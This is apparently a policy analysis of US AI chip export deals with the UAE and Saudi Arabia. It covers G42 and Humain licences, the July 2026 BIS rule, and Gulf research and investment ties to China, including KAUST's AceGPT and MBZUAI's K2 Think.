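The Trump administration dropped that framework as the president began a tour of the Gulf. On 15 May 2025 in Abu Dhabi, the US and the UAE announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a technology agreement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes its main project, a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42 would lead the work with American partners, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre.

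That first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. CEPA estimated that the full 5 gigawatts could power 2.5 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A preliminary agreement allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority of the compute".

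The UAE also agreed to pay for data centres in the United States. Sacks said it would match its own AI infrastructure by funding American infrastructure "at least as large and powerful as that in UAE". The UAE had separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and its trade minister said in July 2026 that it was ahead of schedule. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (Al Otaiba, 2025) lists data centres, energy, chip factories and critical minerals among the investments.

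The UAE would host a great deal of computing power but control little of it. If American companies run four-fifths of the campus, Washington can pressure them directly, so that part is not much of a fallback for the Emirati government. G42's 100,000 chips a year would be more useful, though G42 would still need US permission to add to or replace them.

During the same tour, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund agreed to acquire "several hundred thousand" Nvidia and AMD chips, CEPA reported. The buyer was Humain, a Saudi government-backed AI company. Nvidia would start by shipping it 18,000 GB300s, its most advanced chips at the time, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*. Qatar signed defence, aviation and technology contracts during the visit, but Saudi Arabia and the UAE made the large chip purchases.

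### What Washington approved and what has arrived

G42 and Humain did not receive export licences until six months after the May announcements. On 19 November 2025, the US government authorised each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, and BIS would monitor their compliance. G42 (2025) called the approval a transition "from planning to deployment".

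The approval covered only the beginning of that deployment. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that a server with 72 of these chips uses about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 68 megawatts, which is a third of Stargate UAE's first 200-megawatt stage and about 7% of the full gigawatt. On the day of the approval, Humain announced that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as it had permission to buy. Both companies therefore had to keep the US government satisfied to get the rest.

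The approval was still generous compared with the earlier AI Diffusion Framework, which had a basic cap for the whole country equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. If a GB300 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, G42 alone could buy the equivalent of about 87,000.

The first batch of chips had reached the UAE by May 2026 and more were on the way, according to an Emirati embassy statement in Mujtaba's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. The embassy did not say how many. The first 200 megawatts of the campus are late. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, had expected them in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). In early December, G42's data-centre company had finished the two buildings and was only starting to commission them, according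 to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

Besides G42, Emirati buyers include Aleria, another Abu Dhabi company, which was deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips in August, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). Humain seems to be at an earlier stage. In October it announced a programme with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting in the last quarter of 2026, with larger deployments planned from mid-2027.

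### The July 2026 rule, clause by clause

On 10 July 2026 BIS changed how US export law treats the UAE. The Federal Register text is much narrower on chips than on military and industrial goods, although news reports tended to describe the change as opening the country to American chips.

BIS first removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. Sellers can now use more licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying each time. Before July, for example, a company could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile controls at an Emirati trade fair. BIS also lifted some restrictions on American support for the country's missile and drone programmes. The items remain on the US control list, so a seller still needs either a licence or an applicable exception.

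BIS then added the UAE to Country Group A:5, alongside close US partners. The main benefit is an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which lets exporters send sensitive goods without an individual licence if the buyer, the use and the paperwork meet certain conditions. These goods include military items, some satellites, and equipment for oil production, desalination and nuclear power. In the UAE, unlike in most A:5 countries, BIS allows the exception only if the final recipient and every end user are on a list of approved companies.

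AI chips still need a licence in the UAE unless BIS has exempted the buyer, because BIS did not extend the usual A:5 treatment to them. BIS also rewrote a separate clause on less powerful AI chips to name the UAE. Removing the country from D:4 would otherwise have ended the licence requirement for those chips too.

The exemptions for named recipients are in a new annex, Supplement No. 8.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry date |
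|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, but they may apply | No, but they may apply | Not applicable |

The annex lists the two Emirati companies as Group 42 Holding Ltd (including G42 Cloud Technology LLC) and Core42 Technology Projects LLC, which is G42's cloud business. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations, contractors or grantees, so G42 cannot use it by working on a government contract.

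BIS also promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor that Sheikh Tahnoon controls. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that this promise appears only in the rule's introduction. Sellers to MGX still need a licence for each transaction.

A company that wants to join the list can ask BIS for an opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Approved buyers must still obey separate rules on end users and end uses, so G42 cannot pass its chips to a company on the Entity List. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE to help prevent diversion.

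The American companies got more durable terms than the Emirati company building the campus. OpenAI can receive chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence and with no expiry date, while G42's permission lasts 270 days from the start of the rule. If Washington let that permission lapse, American companies could keep expanding on the same campus. The United States would therefore lose less by carrying out a threat to cut off G42, which would make the threat more believable.

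### What becoming a US company means

BIS wrote in the introduction that G42 and Core42 must apply for authorisation to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define the phrase. Registering a company in Delaware might be enough, or BIS might require an American headquarters or majority American ownership.

Elsewhere in the rule, BIS calls the eight American recipients "U.S.-headquartered". When it decides whether a buyer counts as Chinese, it looks at the headquarters of both the company and its ultimate parent. If BIS applied the same test here, an American subsidiary of G42 would not qualify as long as its ultimate parent was headquartered in Abu Dhabi. But BIS can adopt a looser test, and the commerce secretary would have a lot of discretion either way.

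The text is also slightly inconsistent. Under a note in the annex, the two companies' authorisation expires automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for companies that have become American. G42 would therefore be wise to get published confirmation from BIS even if it had changed its ownership by then.

G42 seems to take the deadline seriously. Five days after the rule appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Bloomberg later reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and said a new US-based vehicle was another option. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already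 own shares in G42, so Washington evidently wanted more than a minority stake.

The Next Web argues that American ownership of G42 would turn a temporary licence into something like a property right. That probably overstates how much the UAE would benefit. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed that Washington can, with little warning, stop an American company from serving foreigners. An American-owned G42 would still move controlled chips to a foreign country. It would also have to follow US law in the rest of its business, and the Emirati government would have less say over the company. A sale would make G42's own access to chips safer, but it would make the company less useful to the UAE as a fallback.

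### Saudi Arabia's and Qatar's terms

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the July rule. It is still in D:4, so sellers need a licence for every shipment of advanced AI chips, whoever the buyer is. The requirement covers xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. xAI needs a licence to send Riyadh the same chips it can send freely to its own operations in Abu Dhabi. In 2025 Humain and G42 were each approved for 35,000 chips, but Humain has had no general exemption since.

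However, BIS has set no date by which Humain must become an American company. Washington attached security and reporting conditions to the November licence, but these are much less intrusive than asking a state to give up ownership of its leading AI company. Saudi Arabia also got its licence without joining Pax Silica, and it had kept warmer ties with Chinese firms than the UAE, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*.

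Qatar also remains in D:4, though it has signed both the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations and hosts Al Udeid, the largest US air base in the Middle East. These ties were evidently not enough to get Qatar the treatment the UAE received. The November 2025 approvals did not include a Qatari company either.

Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf states. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Framework. Without a general framework, each government has to negotiate its own terms and can see what its neighbours got. Saudi Arabia might ask for the UAE's exemptions, and the United States might ask for Humain to become American too.

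### Energy, capital and life after oil

American AI companies want to build faster than the US power grid allows. CFR contrasts slow permits and limited grid capacity in the United States with the Gulf's accommodating regulations and abundant capital and energy. These differences give the companies a reason to want the deals and Washington a reason to allow them.

Gulf energy supply also has limits. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The UAE would have to build many new power stations as well as the data centres. Still, a government that can finance power stations and approve them quickly has an advantage over many countries in Europe and Asia.

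Data centres give Gulf governments a way to earn money from cheap energy and invested oil wealth in an industry that may outlast oil exports. Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. Its chief executive told Semafor that the company had already sold all the capacity it had built or was building. That suggests real demand, although he had an obvious interest in giving that impression.

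This motive predates the US controls. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before BIS restricted chip exports to China, and later founded an AI university. By the timing test set out earlier, the national AI programme looks more like industrial policy and status-seeking than insurance against a cut-off. The insurance motive could still have affected which suppliers the UAE chose and how much it wanted to own.

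Hosting American companies may also help protect the UAE from a chip cut-off, which buying chips alone would not do. CEPA warns that Saudi Arabia and the UAE could gain considerable leverage if American AI companies come to depend on Gulf energy. A cut-off that interrupted OpenAI's service would hurt the US as well as the UAE. But the July rule limits this protection, because BIS can cut off G42's supply without cutting off OpenAI's.

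### Defence ties and the Iran war

The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status only India had held before. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (July 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security linked the UAE's new export-control status mainly to the military partnership, citing this designation and the country's support during Operation Epic Fury, the American military operation against Iran that year. The agency linked the AI chip approvals to the May 2025 framework and added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match investments in the United States.

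The campus and the first chip licences came before the war, but the war may well explain why the UAE moved to A:5 in July and its neighbours did not. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. The benefits also fit this explanation, since the Emirati armed forces received broad access to American military goods and chips, while G42 received a temporary permission with an ownership condition. Military support seems to have gained the UAE more in defence than in commerce.

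This alignment exposed the UAE to attack. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces, and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. The following month, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a target in a video, which included a map showing the site beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed.

*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the UAE has since been redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites around the country. The plans under discussion included underground buildings, air defences, and mountain sites for the most sensitive military work. Reuters relied on six unnamed sources and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. The first two buildings are going ahead on the original campus, and G42 was preparing the next phase there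 in December.

The hedging model does not include the risk that an American data centre in the Gulf becomes a military target because it is American. Using a Chinese supplier might reduce that risk, though probably not by much while US aircraft remain nearby. The UAE has mainly responded by trying to protect the American hardware, and seems to value US military protection enough to accept the added risk.

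### The upheaval at Nvidia

*Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes Jensen Huang losing his position as Nvidia's longtime chief executive in November 2026, after revelations about his private life that also raised fears of Chinese espionage. Huang had promoted national AI programmes to Gulf rulers in person, and G42 and Humain had built their plans around Nvidia's chips.

Jensen Huang's exit did not change the legal position of Gulf buyers. Washington's approvals, the UAE rule and the April 2027 deadline are still in place. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the deals rested on agreements between governments and would survive, though they had lost their main promoter. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but check end uses more carefully and announce fewer new deals. Cabral (2026) also reported in *How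 Jensen Huang's exit could reshape the AI power game* that analysts worried AI diplomacy could become trickier without Huang.

The political risk in Washington has increased. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills after the scandal. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wanted chip controls in the annual defence bill. The executive branch issues export licences, so Congress cannot easily stop a particular shipment to Abu Dhabi, but it can pass laws that slow approvals or attach new conditions. Gulf governments also worried that, even without new laws, officials would become more reluctant to approve further sales.

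G42 had already been looking at chips from companies other than Nvidia. It had also invested in Cerebras, an American chip designer, with US government approval. A second American supplier would help if Nvidia changed its strategy or ran short of chips, but not if Washington stopped issuing licences, because the same rules cover all of these companies.

### The argument over rewarding hedging

Critics of the Gulf deals object that the UAE benefited from its ties with China by agreeing to give them up. G42 worked with Huawei for years, and received American investment and then American chips after it stopped. A country that had never used Huawei would have had no such concession to offer. Other governments might conclude that they should take on a Chinese supplier before they negotiate, or at least not drop one without getting something in return.

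G42 may not have fully given up its ties to China. Senate Banking Democrats cite reports that it moved its Chinese business holdings to another investment firm in Abu Dhabi. If the links only changed owners, Washington got less than it thought in return for chip access. The Democrats also cite a report that US intelligence found G42 had provided technology that China used to improve its missiles. CEPA adds that BIS, which must detect any leak of chips or computing power, lacks the staff and money to do the job well.

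American officials reply that the sales have brought real alignment with the United States. Sacks argued that they would make American technology the global standard before competitors caught up, which leaves less room for Huawei. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) treats the November approvals as part of a wider strategy of "Compute Diplomacy". Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had severed its Chinese ties, to the best of his knowledge, after thorough checks.

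Helberg also described a monitoring system that G42 had agreed to build, which would let American officials confirm that nobody was using the company's Emirati data centres in breach of US export rules. Critics dislike G42's role in designing a system meant to supervise it. Even so, a company that wanted to help China secretly would have reason to refuse outside monitoring, so accepting it is better evidence of alignment than signing the Pax Silica declaration.

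The argument that countries hedging between the US and China do better than loyal allies is weaker now than it was in May 2025. A data centre in Poland can import advanced chips without a licence, and the US government has not asked for it to be American-owned. The UAE got a high-profile project and preferential attention, but its legal terms are still worse than those of most of Europe. Much of what it received can also be explained by its wealth rather than its hedging, since few other countries could offer to pay for data centres on two continents.

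Democrats in Congress offer private payment as a different explanation. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The Senate Banking Democrats list ten later policy decisions that favoured the UAE, and they raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected the suggestion, saying that the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. According to The Next Web, nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

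The sequence of events alone does not prove that the investment influenced policy. Humain and G42 received approvals of the same size on the same day, although Saudi Arabia was not a party to the World Liberty deal, so the investment is less likely to have been the main reason for the November licences. This comparison is less informative about the July rule, which benefited only the UAE, but the war could also explain that rule. If private payment did matter, other governments could learn little from the UAE about whether hedging is worthwhile.

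Washington's demands on G42 have grown. In 2024 it had to give up Chinese equipment and accept Microsoft's audits. By February 2026 it had agreed to build a monitoring system for American officials, and in July it learned that it might have to become an American company. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts roughly this pattern, because a supplier can demand more from a buyer that has given up its alternative. The number of chips at stake also grew enormously over the same period, which could by itself explain the stricter conditions. Still, a government that has not yet dropped its Chinese suppliers could reasonably see G42's experience as a reason to ask for lasting access to US chips before doing so.

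## What Gulf states keep with Chinese research partners and suppliers

G42 gave up its Chinese hardware to get American chips, but the deal covered only G42. Saudi and Emirati universities kept working with Chinese researchers, telecom operators kept Huawei's equipment, and funds in both countries stayed invested in Chinese companies. In January 2025 CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* advised US officials to ask what the Emirati government was doing to separate technology companies other than G42 from China. Whether the remaining ties count as hedging depends on how useful they would be if Washington cut off chip supplies, and on whether anyone keeps them for that reason.

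### Chinese researchers at KAUST and MBZUAI

People from China make up a large part of both King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), Saudi Arabia's leading research university, and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the Emirati government founded in Abu Dhabi in 2019.

| Group | Share from China | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAUST students | 20% | 2023 | University's own figure |
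| KAUST postdoctoral researchers | 34% | 2023 | University's own figure |
| KAUST faculty | 9% | 2023 | University's own figure |
| MBZUAI faculty | 32% (25 of 77) | Early 2025 | Staff directory |
| MBZUAI students | About 30% | Early 2025 | One admissions officer, in private |

The KAUST figures appeared in a 2023 Financial Times article by Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues, *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips*. The MBZUAI figures come from *Silicon Oasis*, by the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Masa Rick.

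These numbers show where people come from, which is a poor guide to whom they work with. Masa Rick's list of 25 includes MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, who is a US citizen. At least 13 of the 25 earned their doctorates at American universities, and only one did so entirely at a mainland Chinese university. MBZUAI seems to recruit mostly from Chinese-born researchers trained at American universities, so a large Chinese share does not necessarily mean strong links to Chinese institutions.

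KAUST deliberately built links with Chinese research partners. Its president at the time, Tony Chan, signed agreements with universities in Shenzhen to share research capabilities and exchange staff. In 2023, KAUST described its exchange with China as "thriving".

### Joint laboratories and papers

In March 2023 MBZUAI agreed to set up laboratories with two Chinese companies, according to *PRC-UAE Collaboration and US Technology Transfer Concerns in Abu Dhabi*, an August 2024 article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Beijing Infinite Brain Technology signed a five-year agreement to develop digital products for brain health. BioMap, which Baidu's chief executive Robin Li founded, joined MBZUAI in a laboratory for biological computing. Huawei also gave researchers affiliated with MBZUAI time on its AI processors, whereas US officials usually worry about Chinese companies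 getting computing power from the Gulf.

The most specific count of joint papers covers one researcher, Mohsen Guizani, a professor of machine learning at MBZUAI. Yu (2024), in *MBZUAI Partners With US Tech, Collaborates With PLA Scientists*, searched the journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) for his articles and found at least 167 with co-authors who listed a Chinese institution. In 31 of them, a co-author worked at a university with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). These universities include the PLA's own and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which are under China's defence industry regulator.

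The count does not measure MBZUAI's ties as a whole. Yu does not give Guizani's total output or the number of papers per year, and describes a long history of collaboration, so some of the 167 articles may predate the university. Collaboration also varies widely between researchers, and Yu presumably chose Guizani because the numbers were high.

Yu's appendix lists 22 papers that MBZUAI researchers wrote with colleagues at the Seven Sons, on subjects such as computer vision, detecting network intrusions and coordinating drones. Seventeen of them had Chinese funding. One also involved Google, and another Microsoft. Yu calls the research "upstream" of possible military uses, which is probably right, but the same is true of a great deal of ordinary computer science.

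Xing (2024) had already complained of "guilt-by-association" in a letter about Jamestown's first article. He wrote that MBZUAI bought its chips legally, published its projects and followed US export controls. In MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024), he said he had never dealt with the Chinese government or its state enterprises over the university's policies, partnerships or sponsorship. That does not rule out agreements with private companies such as BioMap. MBZUAI also has a large American network, including a joint research programme with MIT (Middle East AI News, *MBZUAI, MIT launch joint AI research programme*).

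Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a much larger, global dataset of 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025, drawn from the Web of Science, a database of academic papers. They found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, and they call the years since 2022 "strategic bifurcation". A few Gulf universities could have moved in the opposite direction without visibly changing the global pattern. They would even become more attractive partners for American and Chinese researchers as direct links between the two countries weakened.

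### How KAUST and two Shenzhen institutions built AceGPT

AceGPT is an Arabic language model that KAUST released in September 2023 with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. Its makers wanted a model that reflected Arab culture as well as the language. When they put 20 questions in Arabic to Jais, an Emirati model, only 3 of the 25 personal names in its answers were Arabic, compared with half of the names in AceGPT's answers.

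*AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a Saudi–Chinese project that relied on American models at every stage. The researchers further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on Arabic and English text. They then taught the models to answer questions that people had asked in Arabic on Quora, using replies from OpenAI's GPT-4 as examples. In the last stage, GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used those comparisons to train a second model that scored AceGPT's replies.

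Fifteen of the paper's 19 authors worked in Shenzhen and four at KAUST. The authors set out who did each task:

| Task | KAUST | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Overall design | One person | Five people |
| Further training on Arabic text | One | One |
| Later training stages | None | Five |
| Building the local dataset | None | Two |
| Adapting the model to Arab culture | Two | None |
| Evaluation | Two | Three |
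| Deployment | None | Two |

Eleven KAUST graduate students also helped with the Arabic evaluations. Some of the training text came from a collection published by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. KAUST mainly contributed knowledge of the language and region, while the Shenzhen researchers did most of the engineering.

AceGPT performed well for its size. Arabic speakers preferred the larger AceGPT model to Jais on 83% of 80 questions. Against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, it won 16% of the time, lost 27% and tied on the rest. Its developers warned that it was not safe enough to offer online and should be used only for academic research.

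AceGPT needed little computing power. The further training of both models took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Sixty-four Nvidia A100s would finish that in about three days at 40% of their top speed. A university does not need a national supercomputer for a project like this, and a rule aimed at large clusters would probably not cover it.

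### The fears for KAUST's supercomputer

KAUST was waiting for a new supercomputer, Shaheen III, when AceGPT came out. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), the American company building it, had chosen Nvidia chips, which needed US approval. Kerr and colleagues reported that many people involved had warned KAUST's leaders that the university's Chinese relationships could jeopardize the supercomputer. The staff seem to have been guessing how Washington would react, since the article mentions no US demand about AceGPT.

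KAUST replied that AceGPT was "an individual research project by one of our professors", the mathematician Jinchao Xu, and had not run on its existing supercomputer. It said that only its own administrators and HPE's teams could physically reach Shaheen III or control its system software. Those limits addressed the risk of somebody removing chips or tampering with the machine, but they did not determine who could submit work to it. KAUST did add that research partners could use its computers only under "strict, internationally compliant controls".

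Edward Byrne, who replaced Chan in September 2024, went further, signalling that KAUST would cut its Chinese ties if they threatened its supply of American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *KAUST Unveils ‘Shaheen III,’ the Most Powerful Supercomputer in Middle East* reported that KAUST got the chips in October 2025, under conditions BIS set in the export licence. This was two years after the Financial Times article. AceGPT may have had little to do with the delay, because BIS was tightening chip licensing for the whole region in 2023. The university was willing to promise a change of behaviour before anybody had publicly demanded it, which fits the idea that a threat discourages hedging when a buyer thinks its own conduct will decide the outcome.

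The AceGPT partnership outlived the controversy. The model card for a later version, *AceGPT v1.5 13B*, lists KAUST, both Shenzhen partners and a second Saudi university, King Abdulaziz University. The Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data's project page, *AceGPT*, announced versions of up to 70 billion parameters by the end of 2024. It says the project helps Chinese companies expand in the Middle East, and it offers them joint ventures. KAUST had described the same project as one professor's research, so the partners may have had different plans for it.

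### K2 Think, an Emirati model with a Chinese base

MBZUAI built K2 Think, released in September 2025, on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5 rather than on an American model. Its researchers trained the model to write out long chains of reasoning and gave it extra computing time while it was answering. *K2-Think* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model matched or beat several much larger models in mathematics, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and China's DeepSeek v3.1.

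MBZUAI has its own copy of Qwen2.5, so Alibaba cannot take away its access to the model. The university published K2 Think's weights and code, so Chinese developers can use its improvements as freely as anyone else. MBZUAI depends more on Alibaba continuing to release strong base models, but it could apply much of the same training to an American or European model.

AceGPT and K2 Think show that it is hard to tell which country's technology a model uses from who developed it. AceGPT had 15 authors in Shenzhen but depended on Meta and OpenAI, while K2 Think depended on Alibaba even though it came from a government close to Washington. US officials who counted only Chinese partners would have worried more about AceGPT, although K2 Think used Chinese technology more directly.

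### What research can transfer without moving a chip

China can benefit from an American chip in the Gulf without possessing it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told DW that any benefit depends on whether China can access the chips or the models they produce or run. Research partnerships offer several kinds of access, which US export rules treat very differently.

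| Route | What China could gain | What US rules can cover | What the university decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Time on chips that it cannot import | Conditions in the chip licence, and some military uses | Who gets an account, and for what |
| Shared methods | Ways to get more from the chips it has | Controlled technology that is not public | Which partners and subjects to accept |
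| Trained people | Researchers with experience of large clusters | Controlled technology that staff see at work | Whom to admit and hire |
| Papers and open models | Results and files anyone can use | Very little after publication | Whether to publish, and when |

Remote access is the route closest to smuggling in its effect. Under US rules, using a distant computer has not generally counted as an export, but BIS can limit access through the licence for the machine. For example, it could require a university to check users' employers and keep records of their work. Without such a condition, the university's own account policy is the main safeguard. Xing compared access at MBZUAI to that of international students at American universities. The comparison is fair within limits, but in both places Chinese students can use chips they could not buy at home.

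The amount of computing power also matters. MBZUAI's website advertised more than 800 Nvidia processors in 2024, and Masa Rick's source lists 400 A100s and 400 older V100s. Those 800 equal fewer than 200 H100s by the performance score in US rules, which is about 0.2% of the computing power that Cottier and Bye estimated for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. Chinese researchers could not have trained a frontier model even with all 800 processors. Access to the supercomputer Shaheen III, which ranked eighteenth in the world in November 2025, would be more useful.

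Export rules generally don't restrict sharing methods through published papers, research intended for publication, or open model files that anyone can download. A professor in Abu Dhabi can usually still write a public paper with staff from the Seven Sons, even though those universities are on the Entity List. US citizens face extra restrictions on helping certain Chinese military and intelligence users.

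US law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in Abu Dhabi. This would apply to secret chip designs, for instance, but not usually to training a model on a chip, because the user does not learn how to make the chip. The rule also cannot stop people from using general skills elsewhere. Yu gives examples of researchers who left MBZUAI for posts at the Seven Sons, and they took what they had learned about training models with them.

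Critics, including Exovera in *MBZUAI University Ties to China and Russia* (2025), call MBZUAI a possible "pass through" between American researchers and countries under US restrictions. To prevent this, universities would have to turn away partners and students whom export law allows, and would lose some of the people who make their research worth supporting. Few will therefore do so unless a chip licence depends on it.

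### Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent in networks and clouds

Chinese companies' largest physical presence in the Gulf is in telecoms and ordinary cloud computing. Huawei helped build 5G networks in most Gulf states despite US objections, as the Middle East Institute noted around the end of 2022. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent also set up data centres or supplied networks across Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain. Much of that infrastructure was still running in June 2026, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026).

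The Emirati telecoms company e& launched a service with Microsoft that processes data close to 5G users instead of in a distant data centre, and a similar one with Huawei a few months later. Masa Rick takes the Huawei deal as evidence that the UAE is playing both sides. But e& could equally have wanted two suppliers for the same product, which is normal in the telecoms industry.

These services would only partly make up for a loss of US chips. A Chinese cloud company could store a ministry's records, run its websites and perhaps answer questions with a small open-weight model. Training large models is harder because Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need a US licence for advanced AI chips, so Alibaba's data centres in the Gulf cannot simply buy the Nvidia chips that Microsoft's can. AcademicJobs reported that BIS repeated the licence requirement in guidance on 1 June 2026.

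They could install Huawei's Ascend chips instead, but Huawei has few to spare and had not managed to sell any to Gulf data centres by August 2026. BIS has also said that using Ascend chips can break US export rules, and the United States has pressed Saudi Arabia to avoid Chinese AI technology, according to EnterpriseAM. For now, a Chinese cloud in the Gulf is a much better fallback for everyday computing than for frontier AI.

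Replacing a phone network is slow and expensive, so Gulf operators have reason to keep Huawei's equipment even if they would choose another supplier today. Through this equipment, Huawei also has local engineers and customers who could help it sell AI services later. A government hedging between the US and China may value those contacts more than the equipment.

### Money in Chinese companies

Gulf funds also own stakes in China's AI industry. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, invested in Chinese generative AI in 2024, when US restrictions had made it hard for Chinese generative AI companies to raise money abroad. "The Saudis don't want Silicon Valley dominating this industry," a person close to the fund told the Financial Times, according to Al-Monitor (2024). This is one of the few statements in which someone close to a Gulf investor cites strategic balance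 rather than profit as the reason for a Chinese tie.

Lunate, the Abu Dhabi firm that took over G42's Chinese investments, also belongs to Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire, and CSIS researchers considered the move closer to a reorganisation than a divestment. Masa Rick puts the amount transferred at $105 billion, but that is more likely the total Lunate manages. The same article says that Lunate's holding in Alibaba had reached 30.48%. A stake that large would have been worth tens of billions of dollars, so the figure is probably Alibaba's weight in one of Lunate's funds.

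Shares in a Chinese AI company give a Gulf state little protection against losing American chips. They earn money and may bring early access to a product, but a minority investor in Riyadh cannot order the company to supply Saudi Arabia in a crisis. Such investments are more useful for staying on good terms with Beijing.

### The allegation about Chinese missiles

The most serious allegation, which Senate Banking Democrats cited against G42, concerns missiles. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2022 that G42 had supplied technology that China used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles, according to the Financial Times' *China upgraded missiles using UAE technology, Biden spies said* (2025), which cited six people familiar with the matter. Two of them said the technology had gone to Huawei, according to Middle East Eye's summary.

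Two accounts based on the same Financial Times report differ on what the technology was. According to *Big Expose*, an Indian news article, US officials believed that it included software for optimising a missile's flight, which could also have civilian uses. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, describes components for targeting and flight systems, and says that Huawei passed the technology to the PLA (FDD, 2025).

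Having six sources makes the account more credible, but all of them were anonymous, some may have been describing the same few documents, and nobody has published the intelligence. The events date from before G42 removed its Huawei equipment, so even if the account is correct, it does not show that technology is still reaching the PLA. The allegation does not involve any transfer of Nvidia hardware, which suggests that software and expertise can matter as much as chips.

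In January 2024, G42 had responded to broader accusations from Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on China. He said the company kept "active relationships" with blacklisted organisations, including Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI. G42 replied that it had partners all over the world, some of them Chinese, and that this was "standard practice among global technology companies", Space War reported. The reply was a reasonable defence of having Chinese partners, but it does not rebut a claim about what a particular partner received.

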